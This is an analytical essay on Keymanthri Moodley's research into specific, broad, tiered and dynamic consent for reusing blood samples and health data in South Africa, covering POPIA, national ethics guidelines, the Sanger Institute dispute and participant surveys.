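# Keymanthri Moodley on consent to health data sharing in South Africa

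## Consent to later use of samples and health data

Keymanthri Moodley is a family physician and bioethicist at Stellenbosch University in South Africa. Since the early 2010s, Moodley and various co-authors have studied how people should consent when researchers want to reuse their blood samples or health data for a purpose other than the original study or care. Moodley directs the university's Division of Medical Ethics and Law, has run clinical trials and has served on the council that writes the country's research ethics guidelines, according to the university's web page *REDSSA Conceptual Team*. Moodley and Stuart Rennie lead REDSSA, a project on the ethics of data science.

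Moodley's work on this subject started with blood samples. Van Schalkwyk, de Vries and Moodley (2012), in *It's for a good cause, isn't it?*, interviewed 20 people who had joined a tuberculosis study in the Western Cape, and Moodley, Sibanda and colleagues (2014), in *It's my blood*, questioned 200 participants at six research sites. The work extended to health data through genetic testing. Staunton and Moodley (2016), in *Data mining and biological sample exportation from South Africa*, criticised a plan by Discovery Health, a large health funder, to offer its members cheaper genetic tests. In return, the members' results, and probably their samples, would go to the United States for storage, research and possible commercial use. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Moodley argued that electronic data collection had "opened the floodgates" for misuse of research data from the Global South, according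 to *Gaps in ethics rules could leave South Africa's population open to exploitation* in Research Professional News.

Researchers call this later use secondary use, and it fits badly with ordinary informed consent, in which a participant agrees to a single study after a researcher describes its purpose and risks. In *Challenges in biobank governance in Sub-Saharan Africa*, Staunton and Moodley (2013) explain that this does not work in a biobank, an organised store of samples and linked information about the donors, because nobody knows what the later studies will be when the donor signs. A scientist quoted in *It's all about trust* (Moodley and Singh, 2016) gave the same reason for storing samples in a way that would suit any question: "I don't know what the research question is going to be". To get consent for each new study, researchers would have to find every donor again, which Staunton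 and Moodley warn could sharply reduce the number of samples available.

Once names are removed from samples, donors can no longer withdraw their samples or receive results from them, and researchers can no longer add new medical information. For example, a virologist who keeps blood from HIV patients might later test it for drug resistance, but the result can help a patient only if the sample is still linked to that patient. Anonymity is also less secure than it once seemed. Some of the researchers whom Moodley and Singh interviewed called it a "myth", because a genetic sequence can itself identify a person.

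Donors in South Africa also have historical reasons to care where their samples go. Moodley and Singh describe a one-way flow of samples out of Africa and attribute waning trust in medical research partly to past exploitation. An article on Stellenbosch University's website cites the West African Ebola outbreak of 2014 to 2016, when thousands of specimens left the continent without consent. *Allegations of misuse of African DNA in the UK* (2021) covers the alleged commercialisation of South African genetic material by research institutes in South Africa and abroad.

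Human Heredity and Health in Africa (H3Africa), the programme that did most to spread biobanking on the continent, was partly a response to that history. The US National Institutes of Health and the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, launched it in 2010 to study the genetic and environmental causes of common diseases in Africa, and to build biobanks there so that fewer samples would have to leave. By 2015 it had 26 funded projects (Munung, Marshall and colleagues, 2015, *Obtaining informed consent for genomics research in Africa*). H3Africa issued template wording for consent forms but let each project choose its own consent model.

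### The Act, the committees and the guidelines

The National Health Act of 2003 replaced the Human Tissue Act of 1983 and now governs how South African researchers and hospitals collect, use and dispose of human blood and tissue, as *Stakeholder perspectives on the ethico-legal dimensions of biobanking in South Africa* sets out. Under the Act, every institution that conducts health research must have a research ethics committee (REC) or access to one, and the committee must approve a study before it begins. Staunton and Moodley found in 2013 that the Act required informed consent for the original donation but did not address later use, and that the ethics guidelines at the time required each institution to write its own rules on when to ask donors for consent again.

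That approach depended heavily on research ethics committees. South Africa had 33 registered committees when Moodley and colleagues wrote in 2014, and their funding and ethics training varied. One researcher complained to Moodley and Singh that the people reviewing biobank proposals could not tell viral genomics from human genomics.

National guidance on consent is now much fuller. The third edition of the National Department of Health's *South African Ethics in Health Research Guidelines* (2024) replaced the 2015 edition. It has been revised twice since, most recently as version 3.2 in May 2026, but neither revision lists any change to the passages on consent models. The guidelines define specific, tiered and broad consent, but not dynamic consent, and rule out blanket consent as "not acceptable". The earlier guidelines called blanket consent only "not recommended" and leaned towards broad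 consent, according to *South Africa's new standard material transfer agreement*.

### Five models of consent

*Stakeholder perspectives on the ethico-legal dimensions of biobanking in South Africa* found that some of the participating researchers, clinicians, biobank staff and committee members could not identify the different consent models.

Specific consent is permission for one described study, and any further use needs new consent. The National Department of Health applies this strictly, so without new consent a research team may not store leftover blood for later use or share blood or data with other researchers, and it must dispose of whatever remains when the study ends.

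Under broad consent, participants agree once to a type of research and a procedure for approving it, rather than to a particular study, as in specific consent. Future studies need not be known at the time, but they must stay within stated limits, such as review by an ethics committee. On a South African consent form, researchers should state, among other things, the types of later research, whether samples may be shared or exported, how long they will be stored, and whether the donor wants to hear about new studies. The department also requires later research to fall "within the scope of the current research", even if its precise topic is still unclear.

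Blanket consent is one-time permission for any future use. In principle, it differs clearly from broad consent because it promises donors no further review and sets no limit on the subject of the research, but the two can be hard to tell apart in practice. *Evaluating models of consent in changing health research environments* (Wiertz and Boldt, 2022), which calls blanket consent "general consent", found no common standard for distinguishing them. Munung and colleagues examined consent forms from 13 H3Africa projects and classed seven as broad, five as tiered, one as specific and none as blanket. Yet seven of the 13 projects placed no restriction on later use. Only the review of later requests distinguishes such forms from blanket consent, and the reviewer was not always an ethics committee. Four projects assigned the review to a special committee, a group of researchers or the biobank itself,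 and one assigned it to the funding agency.

A tiered consent form lets donors accept or refuse separate kinds of future use, such as research on other diseases, export or commercial use. Donors therefore set some of the limits themselves, whereas a broad consent form only lets them accept or refuse the researchers' limits as a whole. How much choice donors have depends on the options listed. Two H3Africa projects let them choose only between having the sample destroyed and having it placed in a biobank, while two others also let them choose between research in a related field and all future research.

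Dynamic consent lets participants follow how their samples and data are used and change their choices over time, usually by phone or through a website. A tiered consent form, by contrast, records the donor's choices on the day of signing. Wiertz and Boldt argue that dynamic consent is, strictly speaking, a communication platform rather than a separate consent model, because researchers can use it either to ask about each study separately or to store a broad permission that the participant may later narrow. One of the researchers in Moodley and Singh's study imagined donors getting a message on their cell phones when a laboratory turned their samples into cell lines or passed them to a drug company.

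### An illustration: one patient, four requests

In an invented case, a tuberculosis patient in Cape Town gives blood to a university study and lets the researchers link it to a medical record. Over the next few years, the university receives four requests for the study's samples or data. Another team at the university wants to study tuberculosis, a group abroad wants to study HIV, a company wants to develop a genetic test, and a team wants to train an AI model to diagnose tuberculosis from medical records.

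Suppose the broad form covered "tuberculosis and related infections" and allowed export, but did not mention genetics or commercial use. Suppose also that on the tiered form the patient agreed to export and to research on tuberculosis and other diseases, but refused commercial use.

| Form signed | Second tuberculosis study | HIV study abroad | Company's genetic test | Diagnostic AI model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
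| Specific | Ask the patient | Ask the patient | Ask the patient | Ask the patient |
| Broad | Yes, after REC review | Depends on how the REC reads "related infections" | Ask the patient | Probably yes, after REC review |
| Blanket (not acceptable in South Africa) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tiered | Yes, after REC review | Yes, after REC review | No | Unclear: the form has no box for AI |
| Dynamic | Patient's current choice, plus REC review | Patient's current choice, plus REC review | Patient's current choice, plus REC review | Patient's current choice, plus REC review |

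The second tuberculosis study is the only easy case to decide. If the patient signed the specific consent form, the blood should no longer exist when the request arrives, unless the first team asked to keep it before their study closed. With the broad or tiered form, the committee only has to confirm that the new study fits what the patient signed.

In the HIV study, broad consent leaves the committee to decide what counts as "related infections". HIV and tuberculosis often occur together, so one committee might include tuberculosis and another might not. Whatever the form of consent, the foreign group also needs an export permit from the Director-General of Health and a material transfer agreement, a contract that sets what the recipient may do with the samples. *Protecting participants in health research* (Labuschaigne and colleagues, 2019) describes a national version of this contract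 as a safeguard for samples sent abroad. If the medical record is sent abroad, POPIA, South Africa's data protection law, also applies. These requirements do not give the patient a further say, and they are not always met. According to Stellenbosch University, institutions sometimes share samples or data without a signed agreement.

Two rules of the National Department of Health apply to the company's request. Researchers who plan genetic work must say so in the consent document, and nobody may commercialise samples or data that an institution has shared for research only. The broad form in the example satisfies neither rule, so the university has to go back to the patient. With the tiered form, the patient has already refused, so the university can answer the company sooner.

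Consent forms tend to classify future research by disease rather than method, so a patient who agreed to "tuberculosis research" may have pictured laboratory work, not an AI model. The department concedes that researchers cannot always foresee which analytic tools they will use. The guidelines exempt research that concerns only machine capability and has no human participants, but they warn committees not to assume that studies of anonymised data need no oversight, and recommend that committees bring in data science experts.

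Where no earlier consent covers a new use, the committee may also waive the need for new consent if the research poses no more than minimal risk, has important social value and would not be practicable without the waiver. The AI team is the most likely of the four to meet the last condition, because it may want thousands of records. It is hard to see how a waiver could properly apply to a patient who had already been asked and had ticked "no".

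Suppose that the first study enrolled 500 people, roughly the size of the tuberculosis study from which van Schalkwyk and colleagues drew their interviewees. With specific consent, the university would have to approach all 500 for each of the four requests, or 2,000 approaches in total. Many would fail because, as researchers told Moodley and Singh, patients in South Africa move often and change their phone numbers. One researcher put the cost of asking donors again in the "millions". With the broad form, the university approaches all 500 donors once about the company's request, and again if the committee decides that HIV is out of scope. Tiered consent avoids most of those approaches, but staff must keep each donor's answers attached to the right sample and leave out the refusals every time. Munung and colleagues report that one H3Africa project began with tiered consent and switched to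 broad consent for pragmatic reasons.

Dynamic consent could replace the 2,000 approaches with 2,000 phone messages. Each message costs little, but somebody has to build and run the platform, and Wiertz and Boldt note that advocates of dynamic consent usually propose it for a whole health system because small versions are less efficient. Messages also won't reach donors whose numbers have changed. Donors who repeatedly face similar questions may stop reading and agree out of habit, which is known as consent fatigue. Most of the researchers in Moodley and Singh's study preferred to ask once for broad consent.

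## Whether broad consent is informed and lawful

Broad consent means researchers do not have to ask donors again, but Moodley doubts that donors know what they are agreeing to. In *Africa's genetic material is still being misused*, Moodley (2020) called broad consent particularly contentious in poor countries, where donors often do not understand the scientific language on the form.

The argument's premise is that consent counts only if the donor understands what it authorises. But when a donor signs a broad consent form, nobody knows exactly which studies will use the sample, which countries it will go to or whether a company will profit from it. The consent may therefore not be informed. Broad consent may also weaken the donor's claim to a share of the benefits, because a donor who never heard that the sample could make money had no chance to bargain or refuse.

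### What a donor has to understand

Difficult language is a problem for broad consent, but a form for a single genetic study can be just as hard to read. Moodley recommends that community representatives on ethics committees check whether consent forms explain commercial use and sharing in suitable language. These checks would help with both kinds of form.

Broad consent poses a distinct problem because some of the information about future research does not exist when the donor consents. Prinsen (2024), in *Introducing dynamic consent for improved trust and privacy in research*, argues that consent given without this information is not fully informed and is therefore invalid. Defenders of broad consent reply that a donor can understand and accept an arrangement without knowing every decision that will follow from it, much as a person who appoints a trustee does. *‘It is an entrustment’*,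 a paper on biobanks in sub-Saharan Africa, builds this idea into its definition of broad consent, which covers future research of any kind but only with "appropriate governance processes in place".

Another defence of broad consent, which Wiertz and Boldt discuss, is that the main danger to a biobank donor is a leak or misuse of personal information, and that this danger depends much more on the biobank's security and rules than on any particular study. If so, telling donors about each study is neither necessary nor sufficient to inform them of the risk. Wiertz and Boldt object that the argument reduces self-determination to avoiding harm, when people may also want to decide which research to support. A donor might be willing to give blood for tuberculosis research but not for a company's product, even if both were safe. This objection seems right, and it explains why commercial use matters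 so much in Moodley's argument.

How much is unknown depends on how broad the consent is. *Stakeholder views on informed consent models for future use of biological samples* defines broad consent as access for all unspecified future research "anytime and anywhere", and Moodley's 2020 article also describes it as allowing indefinite future use. The objection is strong against consent of that kind. The current South African guidelines are narrower. Besides the limit on scope, the National Department of Health requires researchers to describe likely uses as fully as possible. Commercial use remains a gap because the department does not include it among its examples of what a broad consent form should cover.

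The cost of asking donors again may justify broad consent, but it does not make that consent better informed. Wiertz and Boldt treat cost as a reason for compromise rather than a refutation of the donor's right to decide. Broad consent also gives donors a chance to refuse, which they may not otherwise get. Where no earlier consent covers future research, the department's guidelines allow some research on de-identified samples without new consent if it is unlikely to harm the donor, family or community.

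If donors are consenting to a system of oversight, the system has to work. *Ethical and practical issues to consider* (Staunton, Adams and colleagues, 2019) reports on a meeting of more than 30 specialists in Cape Town. Participants described ethics committees as overworked and under-resourced, and worried that some lacked the expertise to review data sharing. Biobanks had begun to add data access committees, which decide who may use stored data, but it was unclear how well these worked. One researcher in Moodley and Singh's study admitted that after exporting samples, "there's no way I can monitor what they do with the samples".

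### What researchers and biobank staff told Moodley and Singh

Moodley and Singh interviewed 21 people who worked with stored samples in the Western Cape, Gauteng and KwaZulu-Natal, in fields such as virology, HIV and tuberculosis. Most preferred broad consent, but some thought tiered consent showed more respect for donors' autonomy and would build more trust. The preference for broad consent was therefore largely a judgement about what researchers could manage, and is weak evidence of which model they considered fairest.

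Researchers who worked with indigenous communities doubted that broad consent would be acceptable everywhere. One expected the San Council, which represents San people in South Africa, to refuse broad consent but accept narrow, specific consent and consider later requests. This was the researcher's prediction, not a statement by the council, but it suggests that asking for consent again is easier where researchers can approach a body that represents the community.

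In 2019, Singh and Moodley interviewed 25 biobankers, clinicians, researchers, postgraduate students and ethics committee members for *Stakeholder perspectives on the ethico-legal dimensions of biobanking in South Africa*. At least six did not know the different consent models. This is a problem for the defence of broad consent, which relies on people in such jobs to apply the limits that donors accepted. Interviewees were also generally unsure how to share benefits with donors, so Singh and Moodley went back to four biobanking experts by email to clarify this.

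In the interviews, staff who collected samples could describe how they obtained consent, but those who worked with stored samples had little contact with donors. One clinician who also ran a biobank complained that people "just see it as colourless liquid" and forget that it came from a human being. Singh and Moodley suggest that this distance from donors grows, and accountability weakens, when researchers pass samples on to others.

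Both studies used small, purposive samples, with people chosen for their experience rather than at random. In the later study, interviewees also recommended others, and 18 of the 25 worked at two universities. Six of the 25 did not know the consent models, but this does not mean that a quarter of South Africa's biobank staff don't know them. The interviews do show that the gap exists even among people close to biobanking, and how it might arise. Neither study interviewed donors, so they cannot show how well donors understood broad consent. Moodley's earlier survey did question participants, and almost half of them opposed leaving later decisions to an ethics committee.

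### The dispute with the Wellcome Sanger Institute

In 2019, Stellenbosch University accused the Wellcome Sanger Institute, a British genetics research centre, of planning to commercialise African DNA without consent. The samples came from indigenous groups in countries including South Africa and Botswana, according to TimesLIVE's *Stellenbosch University demands return of DNA samples* (2019).

According to Singh and Moodley, a South African research site first shared the samples with a university in the United States, with export permits and the donors' consent. The samples then went to the Sanger Institute for genome analysis, as the material transfer agreement allowed. The institute allegedly shared them with a third party to make gene chips for rapid genetic testing. The South African university said that it had not known about this, that the donors had not consented and that no data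 sharing agreement covered the third party.

Stellenbosch demanded the return of the samples and data in March 2019. In October, TimesLIVE reported that the university had received neither. At about the same time, Research Professional News' *Stellenbosch in touch with communities involved in Sanger DNA study* reported that the university said some samples had come back.

The Sanger Institute denied the allegations, which it attributed to a former employee. It said an independent barrister had investigated in 2018 and found no wrongdoing. Intellectual property lawyers had then concluded that the institute had not breached a contract or infringed anyone's intellectual property. The institute acknowledged that a person working there had made a "potential commercialisation proposal", but said it had not pursued the proposal, had sold no products based on the research and would receive no revenue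 from it. The lawyers' conclusion is separate from the question of what the donors had agreed to.

Even if the allegation were true, it would not show that the donors' consent was too broad. They had agreed to research, and commercial use would have broken the terms of a specific consent form as well. The dispute bears more directly on oversight. Export permits and a transfer agreement were in place, yet the university said it did not know where the samples had gone next, which a better consent form would not have solved.

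In *Allegations of misuse of African DNA in the UK*, Moodley and Kleinsmidt asked whether POPIA would prevent a repeat. Most of the Act took effect in July 2020, after the dispute, and enforcement began a year later. They point out that the Act does not cover de-identified samples that nobody can re-identify, but they doubt that genetic samples can ever meet that condition.

Thaldar and Townsend (2021), in *Exempting Health Research from the Consent Provisions of POPIA*, argue that the Act covers only recorded information, such as a donor's name, health details and DNA sequence, and not the blood itself. On that reading, if a laboratory passed on a tube of blood, the Act would apply only to any personal information sent with it.

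Moodley and Kleinsmidt recommend that researchers who offer broad consent discuss commercial use and benefit sharing explicitly with donors. That would give donors information they now often lack, but researchers would still need a way to check what happens to samples after export.

### Two readings of POPIA

POPIA defines consent as a "voluntary, specific and informed expression of will". Under section 13, researchers must collect personal information for a "specific, explicitly defined and lawful purpose". Section 15 requires later use to be compatible with that purpose. Research counts as compatible if researchers use the information only for research and do not publish it in identifiable form.

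Health and genetic information has extra protection. Researchers may use it if the donor consents. Without consent, they must show either that the research serves a public interest and needs the information, or that asking for consent would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. They must also protect donors' privacy.

At the Cape Town meeting, representatives of the Information Regulator, the body that enforces POPIA, said that these requirements would end the use of broad consent. Many of the legal academics present disagreed. Staunton and colleagues side with the academics. They interpret the Act according to its purpose, which is to protect privacy while allowing for other interests, including the free flow of information. They say this reading fits the national ethics guidelines, which already allowed broad consent. In their view, POPIA permits but does not require broad consent,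 and ethics committees should decide whether it suits a particular study.

Thaldar and Townsend reply that "specific" cannot mean "broad". They cite a Constitutional Court ruling that an interpretation based on a law's purpose must still be faithful to its wording, and they accuse Staunton and colleagues of picking out one of the Act's several aims. They also point out that the European Union's data protection law explicitly relaxes the need for specific consent in scientific research, while POPIA has no such provision. As an Act of Parliament, POPIA also overrides the ethics guidelines.

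On this stricter reading, section 15 does not help a biobank that relied on broad consent from the start, because researchers can claim that a later use is compatible with the original purpose only if that purpose was specific. Thaldar and Townsend warn that biobanks might have to contact all their past donors again.

To avoid that, Thaldar and Townsend propose that health researchers ask the Information Regulator for an exemption from the specific consent requirement, provided that an ethics committee approves each study and donors give specific, broad or tiered consent. The regulator may grant an exemption only if the public interest outweighs the loss of privacy "to a substantial degree", so inconvenience to researchers would not be enough. Thaldar and Townsend therefore want the application to include evidence of what South African participants prefer, the kind of evidence Moodley's surveys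 provide. They disagree with Staunton and colleagues about what the law says, but both sides would let researchers use broad consent.

Swales (2022), in *The Protection of Personal Information Act 4 of 2013*, also reads the Act as requiring specific consent, but thinks that some older broad consent may meet that requirement. If a donor agreed in 2015 to a clearly described study and also to unknown future research, the first part of that consent may satisfy section 13, and section 15 may then allow a new study in 2021. Swales is less sympathetic to complaints about the burden of asking again, and argues that mobile phones and the internet should make most participants reachable without disproportionate effort. The researchers Moodley and Singh interviewed had found otherwise.

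The stricter reading fits the wording of the Act better, but it protects donors less than it first appears to, because "specific consent" has a narrower effect under POPIA than under the ethics guidelines. The tuberculosis patient in the earlier example signed a specific consent form. If the first team collected the medical record for a clearly described study, section 15 could allow the second tuberculosis team to use it without asking the patient again, as long as that team also met the conditions for health information. The ethics guidelines would still require new consent. They may therefore give the patient more control than the Act does over later research, which is Moodley's main concern.

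When researchers transfer samples, South Africa's 2018 standard material transfer agreement requires them to seek donors' consent to further research "where reasonably possible". Thaldar and Townsend argue that this requirement overrides the more permissive 2015 ethics guidelines, because the newer of two conflicting rules prevails. The current guidelines date from 2024, so by the same principle they might now prevail.

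Moodley's reading of the law is close to that of Thaldar and Townsend. In the 2020 article, Moodley wrote that strong privacy laws require specific consent, so it was hard to see how researchers could legally obtain broad consent for unspecified future use. Singh and Moodley repeated in 2021 that POPIA requires specific consent, and called for the Act and the ethics guidelines to be made consistent. However, Moodley defines specific consent more loosely than Thaldar and Townsend do, including consent to research on a "disease category" as well as to a single project. A consent form limited to tuberculosis research might therefore meet Moodley's definition but not theirs.

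Moodley does not reject broad consent in every form. The 2020 article favours tiered consent, partly because it also lets donors state their choices on benefit sharing. Moodley and Kleinsmidt accept that a consent form may include broad consent as an option if researchers discuss commercial use openly. Taken together, these papers oppose broad consent when donors are not told who may profit.

### From a binding code to voluntary guidance

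POPIA allows the Information Regulator to approve a code of conduct for a sector, which then becomes binding. In 2020, the Academy of Science of South Africa (ASSAf) began drafting one for research. Gooden and Thaldar (2024), in *The proposed Code of Conduct for Research in South Africa*, trace how the consent rule changed between drafts. The first draft, in 2021, allowed broad consent. The second, in 2022, allowed consent to future uses that were "not speculative" and that researchers described as fully as possible. The third, which ASSAf submitted in April 2023, required consent to "a specifically defined study".

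The regulator declined to approve the third draft. ASSAf (2023) told researchers that most of the objections concerned formal matters, such as scope and enforcement, and that the regulator had not challenged the code's substance. At the time, ASSAf still planned to submit a new version.

Instead, ASSAf turned the code into a voluntary framework, which its council endorsed in May 2025. It attributes the change to concerns about enforceability and inclusivity. Michèle Ramsay, who chairs the ASSAf committee responsible, said the aim was to support all researchers in South Africa, not only ASSAf members, according to Wits University's *New framework demystifies POPIA for researchers* (2025). Ramsay also co-wrote Staunton and colleagues' 2019 paper.

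ASSAf returned to accepting broad consent with the framework. Its *Draft Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), updated that October, states that POPIA requires "active, specific, informed consent", but also that researchers may obtain broad consent for future use. It recommends safeguards such as ethics review of each new use, but does not explain how broad consent meets the requirement to be specific. An earlier draft of the framework, ASSAf (2024), likewise told researchers to be "specific and explicit" about why they collect each piece of information.

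The framework gives researchers some reassurance, but it is not binding, so the regulator or a court could still adopt the stricter reading. For commercial use, ASSAf comes closer to what Moodley and Kleinsmidt wanted. Researchers need explicit consent when they first collect the data, and must generally go back to participants if they did not get it. ASSAf allows an exception where asking again is impossible, but only if the researchers can show a legitimate interest and seek both ethical and legal review.

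## Tiered and dynamic consent, and what participants want

Moodley favours tiered consent partly because of two studies of research participants, one with 20 people and one with 200. Both were about blood and other samples rather than medical records. Many participants wanted a say over later use, but what kind of say is less clear, because neither paper reports offering them a tiered form.

### Interviews with 20 tuberculosis study participants

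Van Schalkwyk and colleagues interviewed 20 people who had given blood and saliva to a study of immunity to tuberculosis. The participants were healthy but had been in close contact with a tuberculosis patient. All had already agreed to let a biobank keep their samples, so the interviews left out anyone who had refused storage. The group was also narrow, as all spoke Afrikaans and were of mixed ancestry, and 15 were unemployed.

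All 20 participants accepted reuse, but 19 set conditions, mainly that the research serve a "good cause". Research that might help the community, such as work on tuberculosis, met this condition. Nine also supported academic research with no obvious local benefit.

No participants wanted researchers to reuse their samples for profit, although some would have agreed in return for a share of the money or investment in the community. For-profit research was a new idea to many of them, and van Schalkwyk and colleagues could not establish exactly what they counted as "for profit". The definition matters because a university study that participants would consider a good cause may still lead to a company selling a test.

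All 20 also favoured giving consent once, but they meant different things by it. Five wanted researchers to list every intended use at the start and get new consent for any other, which is close to specific consent. The others would let researchers reuse the sample for any good cause, and some did not want to be bothered by repeated requests. Six people wanted to hear how researchers were using their samples, though they saw no need to give permission again.

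None of the 20 participants knew what an ethics committee was, or that one had reviewed the study they were in. Instead, they trusted the researchers to mean well and know their field. This trust is a weak basis for secondary use, because the donor may not know the researchers who later use the data.

### The survey of 200 participants

For the larger survey, Moodley and colleagues approached 212 people at four research sites in the Western Cape and two in Pretoria, and 200 took part. Most (77.5%) were comfortable with having their samples stored, while 12% wanted to know the reasons and give permission first. Almost half (49.5%) wanted researchers to contact them each time they reused a sample, and the other half would let an ethics committee decide for them.

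This share is much higher than in the earlier interviews, where five of the 20 participants wanted researchers to come back to them. The demand is also stronger, because those five wanted new consent only for uses that the first form had not described. With only 20 interviews, chance could explain part of the gap. Ignorance of ethics committees is a less likely explanation, because the survey's interviewers explained what a committee does before they asked. Moodley and colleagues suggest that more education about committees might still change people's minds.

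Of the 200 participants, 25 strongly objected to exporting blood. The paper gives this as 10%, but it is 12.5%. Their reasons varied. One person wanted the blood to stay in Africa, another did not want it to go to other African countries, and others objected to Zimbabwe, Israel or the United States.

A larger number, 79 participants (39.5%), would mind if researchers or their organisations made money from the research, and 34 of them wanted a share. A further 19.5% would not mind as long as the research was for a good cause. Moodley and colleagues point out that many consent forms for genetic research say researchers do not intend to share royalties with donors, so some participants may have given up royalties they still expected.

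Most worryingly, one in five participants (20.5%) felt they had no choice about giving the original samples, and one recalled being "instructed to give the sample". Some may have meant only that the study required blood. But if people do not feel free to refuse the first request, adding options to the consent form will not give them much more control.

The survey has its own selection problem. Moodley and colleagues could work only at sites where the lead researcher accepted their questions, and site staff approached participants first, so the sites with the worst consent practices may be missing. The team also could not compare participants' answers with what their consent forms had said.

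### Uganda, Egypt and Nigeria

Both papers compare their results with a survey of 343 people in Uganda by Wendler and colleagues (2005). In that survey, 95% would let researchers reuse their samples without new consent if an ethics committee approved, almost twice the share in the South African survey. Van Schalkwyk and colleagues doubt that all the Ugandan participants understood what a committee was, since none of their own interviewees did. Their doubt is reasonable, but it does not show that better-informed Ugandans would have answered differently.

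In Egypt, Abou-Zeid and colleagues (2010) surveyed 600 patients, and 44.3% wanted the consent form to have a separate section on storage and future use. Moodley and colleagues describe this result as similar to their own. The percentages are close, but the Egyptian patients wanted a choice on the form when they signed it, whereas the South Africans wanted researchers to contact them later. Of the Egyptians who wanted the separate section, 39% (about 17% of everyone surveyed) wanted to be able to limit future research to the illness under study. The Egyptian survey therefore supports tiered consent more directly than the South African one does.

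In a smaller Nigerian study by Igbe and Adebamowo (2012), a quarter of participants did want tiered consent, while half favoured broad consent and a quarter wanted restricted consent.

### From the survey to tiered consent

Moodley and colleagues conclude that tiered consent "appears to be more acceptable" to their participants, but the participants' views on re-contact do not directly support this. Someone who wants researchers to ask each time wants specific consent, or dynamic consent set to ask about every study. A tiered form that only lists kinds of research would let researchers go ahead without asking again.

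A better argument is that the participants were evenly split, so neither broad nor specific consent would suit them all. A tiered form could suit both halves if it included the option "contact me before each new study". Moodley seems to have something like this in mind, because Moodley and Singh later describe a tiered model that includes both specific and broad consent.

Tiered consent with that box would still require many repeat approaches to donors. In the earlier example of a study with 500 donors and four later requests, specific consent meant 2,000 approaches. If 49.5% of donors ticked the box, the university would still have to make about 1,000, half as many as under specific consent.

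The answers on export and profit support tiered consent more directly. Most people did not object to export, but a minority did, and a separate box for export would let each group choose. But a simple yes or no would not let someone refuse export to only one country.

### Studies that named the models

For *Stakeholder views on informed consent models for future use of biological samples*, Stuart Rennie and two colleagues held 34 interviews and six focus groups in Malawi and South Africa. They explained specific, broad, tiered and blanket consent, though not dynamic consent, and asked people which they preferred. In 23 of the interviews and four of the focus groups, people preferred broad and tiered consent to specific consent. Twelve interviewees preferred specific consent and three preferred blanket consent. Some chose more than one model.

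The paper does not supply the missing evidence for tiered consent, because it does not show how many research participants preferred tiered consent to broad consent. It counts the two together and says that people rated them equally. The interviewees were policymakers, funders, ethics committee members, and members of community and patient advisory groups. The 44 research participants took part only in the focus groups, where the paper counts groups rather than people.

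The same paper states that most participants in the 2014 survey preferred tiered consent, but the survey reports no such result. The paper treats a conclusion that Moodley and colleagues drew from the participants' answers as if it were one of those answers.

In *Biobank consent preferences and implications for a mixed consent model*, Ogunrin (2026) reported on interviews and focus groups in a Yoruba community in Nigeria. Most adults over 30 accepted blanket or broad consent, but those aged 18 to 30 wanted researchers to ask again for each study. The community's elders had expected people to reject blanket consent, but most of the older adults did not. Moodley and colleagues do not break down their results by age, so it is unclear whether a similar divide explains the even split in South Africa. Ogunrin recommends letting each participant choose a consent model and change it later, which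 is close to a tiered form with an option to be asked again.

Ogunrin also cites an American study in which people who preferred to give consent for each research project tended to fear research or to feel that being asked for permission showed respect. A biobank might reduce this fear with better security and oversight, but it cannot show that kind of respect without asking for permission.

### Willingness to share health data

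Most of this evidence is about blood and other samples. The largest body of evidence on health data comes from *Worldwide willingness to share health data high*, a 2025 review by Olsen, Dyda and colleagues of 65 studies with about 141,000 participants in 34 countries. They combined 52 of the studies and estimated that 77% of people would share their data for secondary use. Almost all of these studies asked about data without identifying details.

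Agreement varied widely around the 77% average, from 24% to almost 100% in individual studies, and the review's statistics suggest that a new study could find between 27% and 97%. Most of the evidence also comes from high-income countries. For both reasons, it would be a mistake to assume that 77% of South Africans would agree.

About 80% of people would share their data for research, but only 25% would share it with companies for commercial purposes. This reluctance fits the unease about profit in both South African studies, and it makes commercial use the strongest candidate for a separate box on a consent form. However, 56% would share their data with companies for health purposes, which suggests that a single box marked "commercial use" may be too broad. A donor might accept a company that develops a tuberculosis test but refuse one that sells data to advertisers.

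Olsen and colleagues found that, in studies that asked about consent models, people generally preferred broad consent to specific consent, although preferences differed between and even within countries. Willingness to share data does not show what kind of consent people want, because someone can be happy to share and still want researchers to ask first.

### What tiered consent costs

In *Stakeholder perspectives on the ethico-legal dimensions of biobanking in South Africa*, Singh and Moodley call tiered consent a "plausible compromise" between participants' autonomy and scientific progress. They admit that tracking each participant's choices takes resources. The recommendation is their own judgement, since they did not present their interviewees with consent models to compare.

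Each box also limits which samples researchers can use. If donors answered as they did in the 2014 survey, and everyone who objected to export or minded profit ticked "no", a company abroad would lose between 39.5% and 52% of the samples, depending on how much the two groups overlapped. The remaining donors might also differ from those who refused, for example in age or religion, which could distort the results. But these losses are not really an argument for broad consent, because without the boxes researchers would be using those samples against the donors' wishes.

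Complexity may be a smaller problem than it seems. *Meta-consent for the secondary use of health data* tested a related model in which people choose how to give consent for each category of research. Given short explanations and concrete examples, participants of all ages and education levels could make their choices and explain them. The study did not take place in Africa, and staff in a busy South African clinic may not have time for the same explanations.

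### Dynamic consent as a way to carry out the choice

Moodley and Singh treat tiered and dynamic consent as complementary. In their view, tiered consent lets participants choose whether researchers should consult them about later use, and dynamic consent puts that choice into practice. For example, a donor could tick "contact me" on a paper form and then receive the requests by phone. Combining the two is sensible, because ticking the box is useless if the biobank has no way to contact the donor.

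Prinsen makes a fuller case for dynamic consent in South Africa. It would let participants receive results and withdraw from one kind of research without leaving altogether. Prinsen expects this control and openness to build trust, and argues that dynamic consent would fit POPIA because each new request could name a specific purpose. The argument draws on the international literature rather than a trial with South African participants, so the effect on trust there is still a prediction.

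It is doubtful that letting participants approve each new project would reduce the need for ethics committees, which Prinsen lists as an advantage of dynamic consent. South African law would still require committee approval, and participants are badly placed to judge whether a study's design is sound or its data security adequate. Prinsen later concedes that dynamic consent may leave participants responsible for decisions they do not fully understand.

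Dynamic consent faces serious practical obstacles, most of which Prinsen describes. Somebody has to pay for the platform, skilled staff and sometimes participants' devices. Many people in African countries lack internet access or the skills to use it, which may be the greatest barrier. Poorer people may be less likely to sign up, so a system meant to give participants more control could give it mainly to those who are better off. Dynamic consent also does little for samples already collected, unless researchers can still reach the donors.

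Because donors change phone numbers, a biobank also has to decide what to do when they don't reply. If it treats silence as refusal, it will gradually lose the use of samples from people who move often, but if it treats silence as consent, donors who never saw the message will appear to have agreed. The fairest solution may be to let donors choose when they first sign, with the option of leaving the decision to an ethics committee if researchers cannot reach them.

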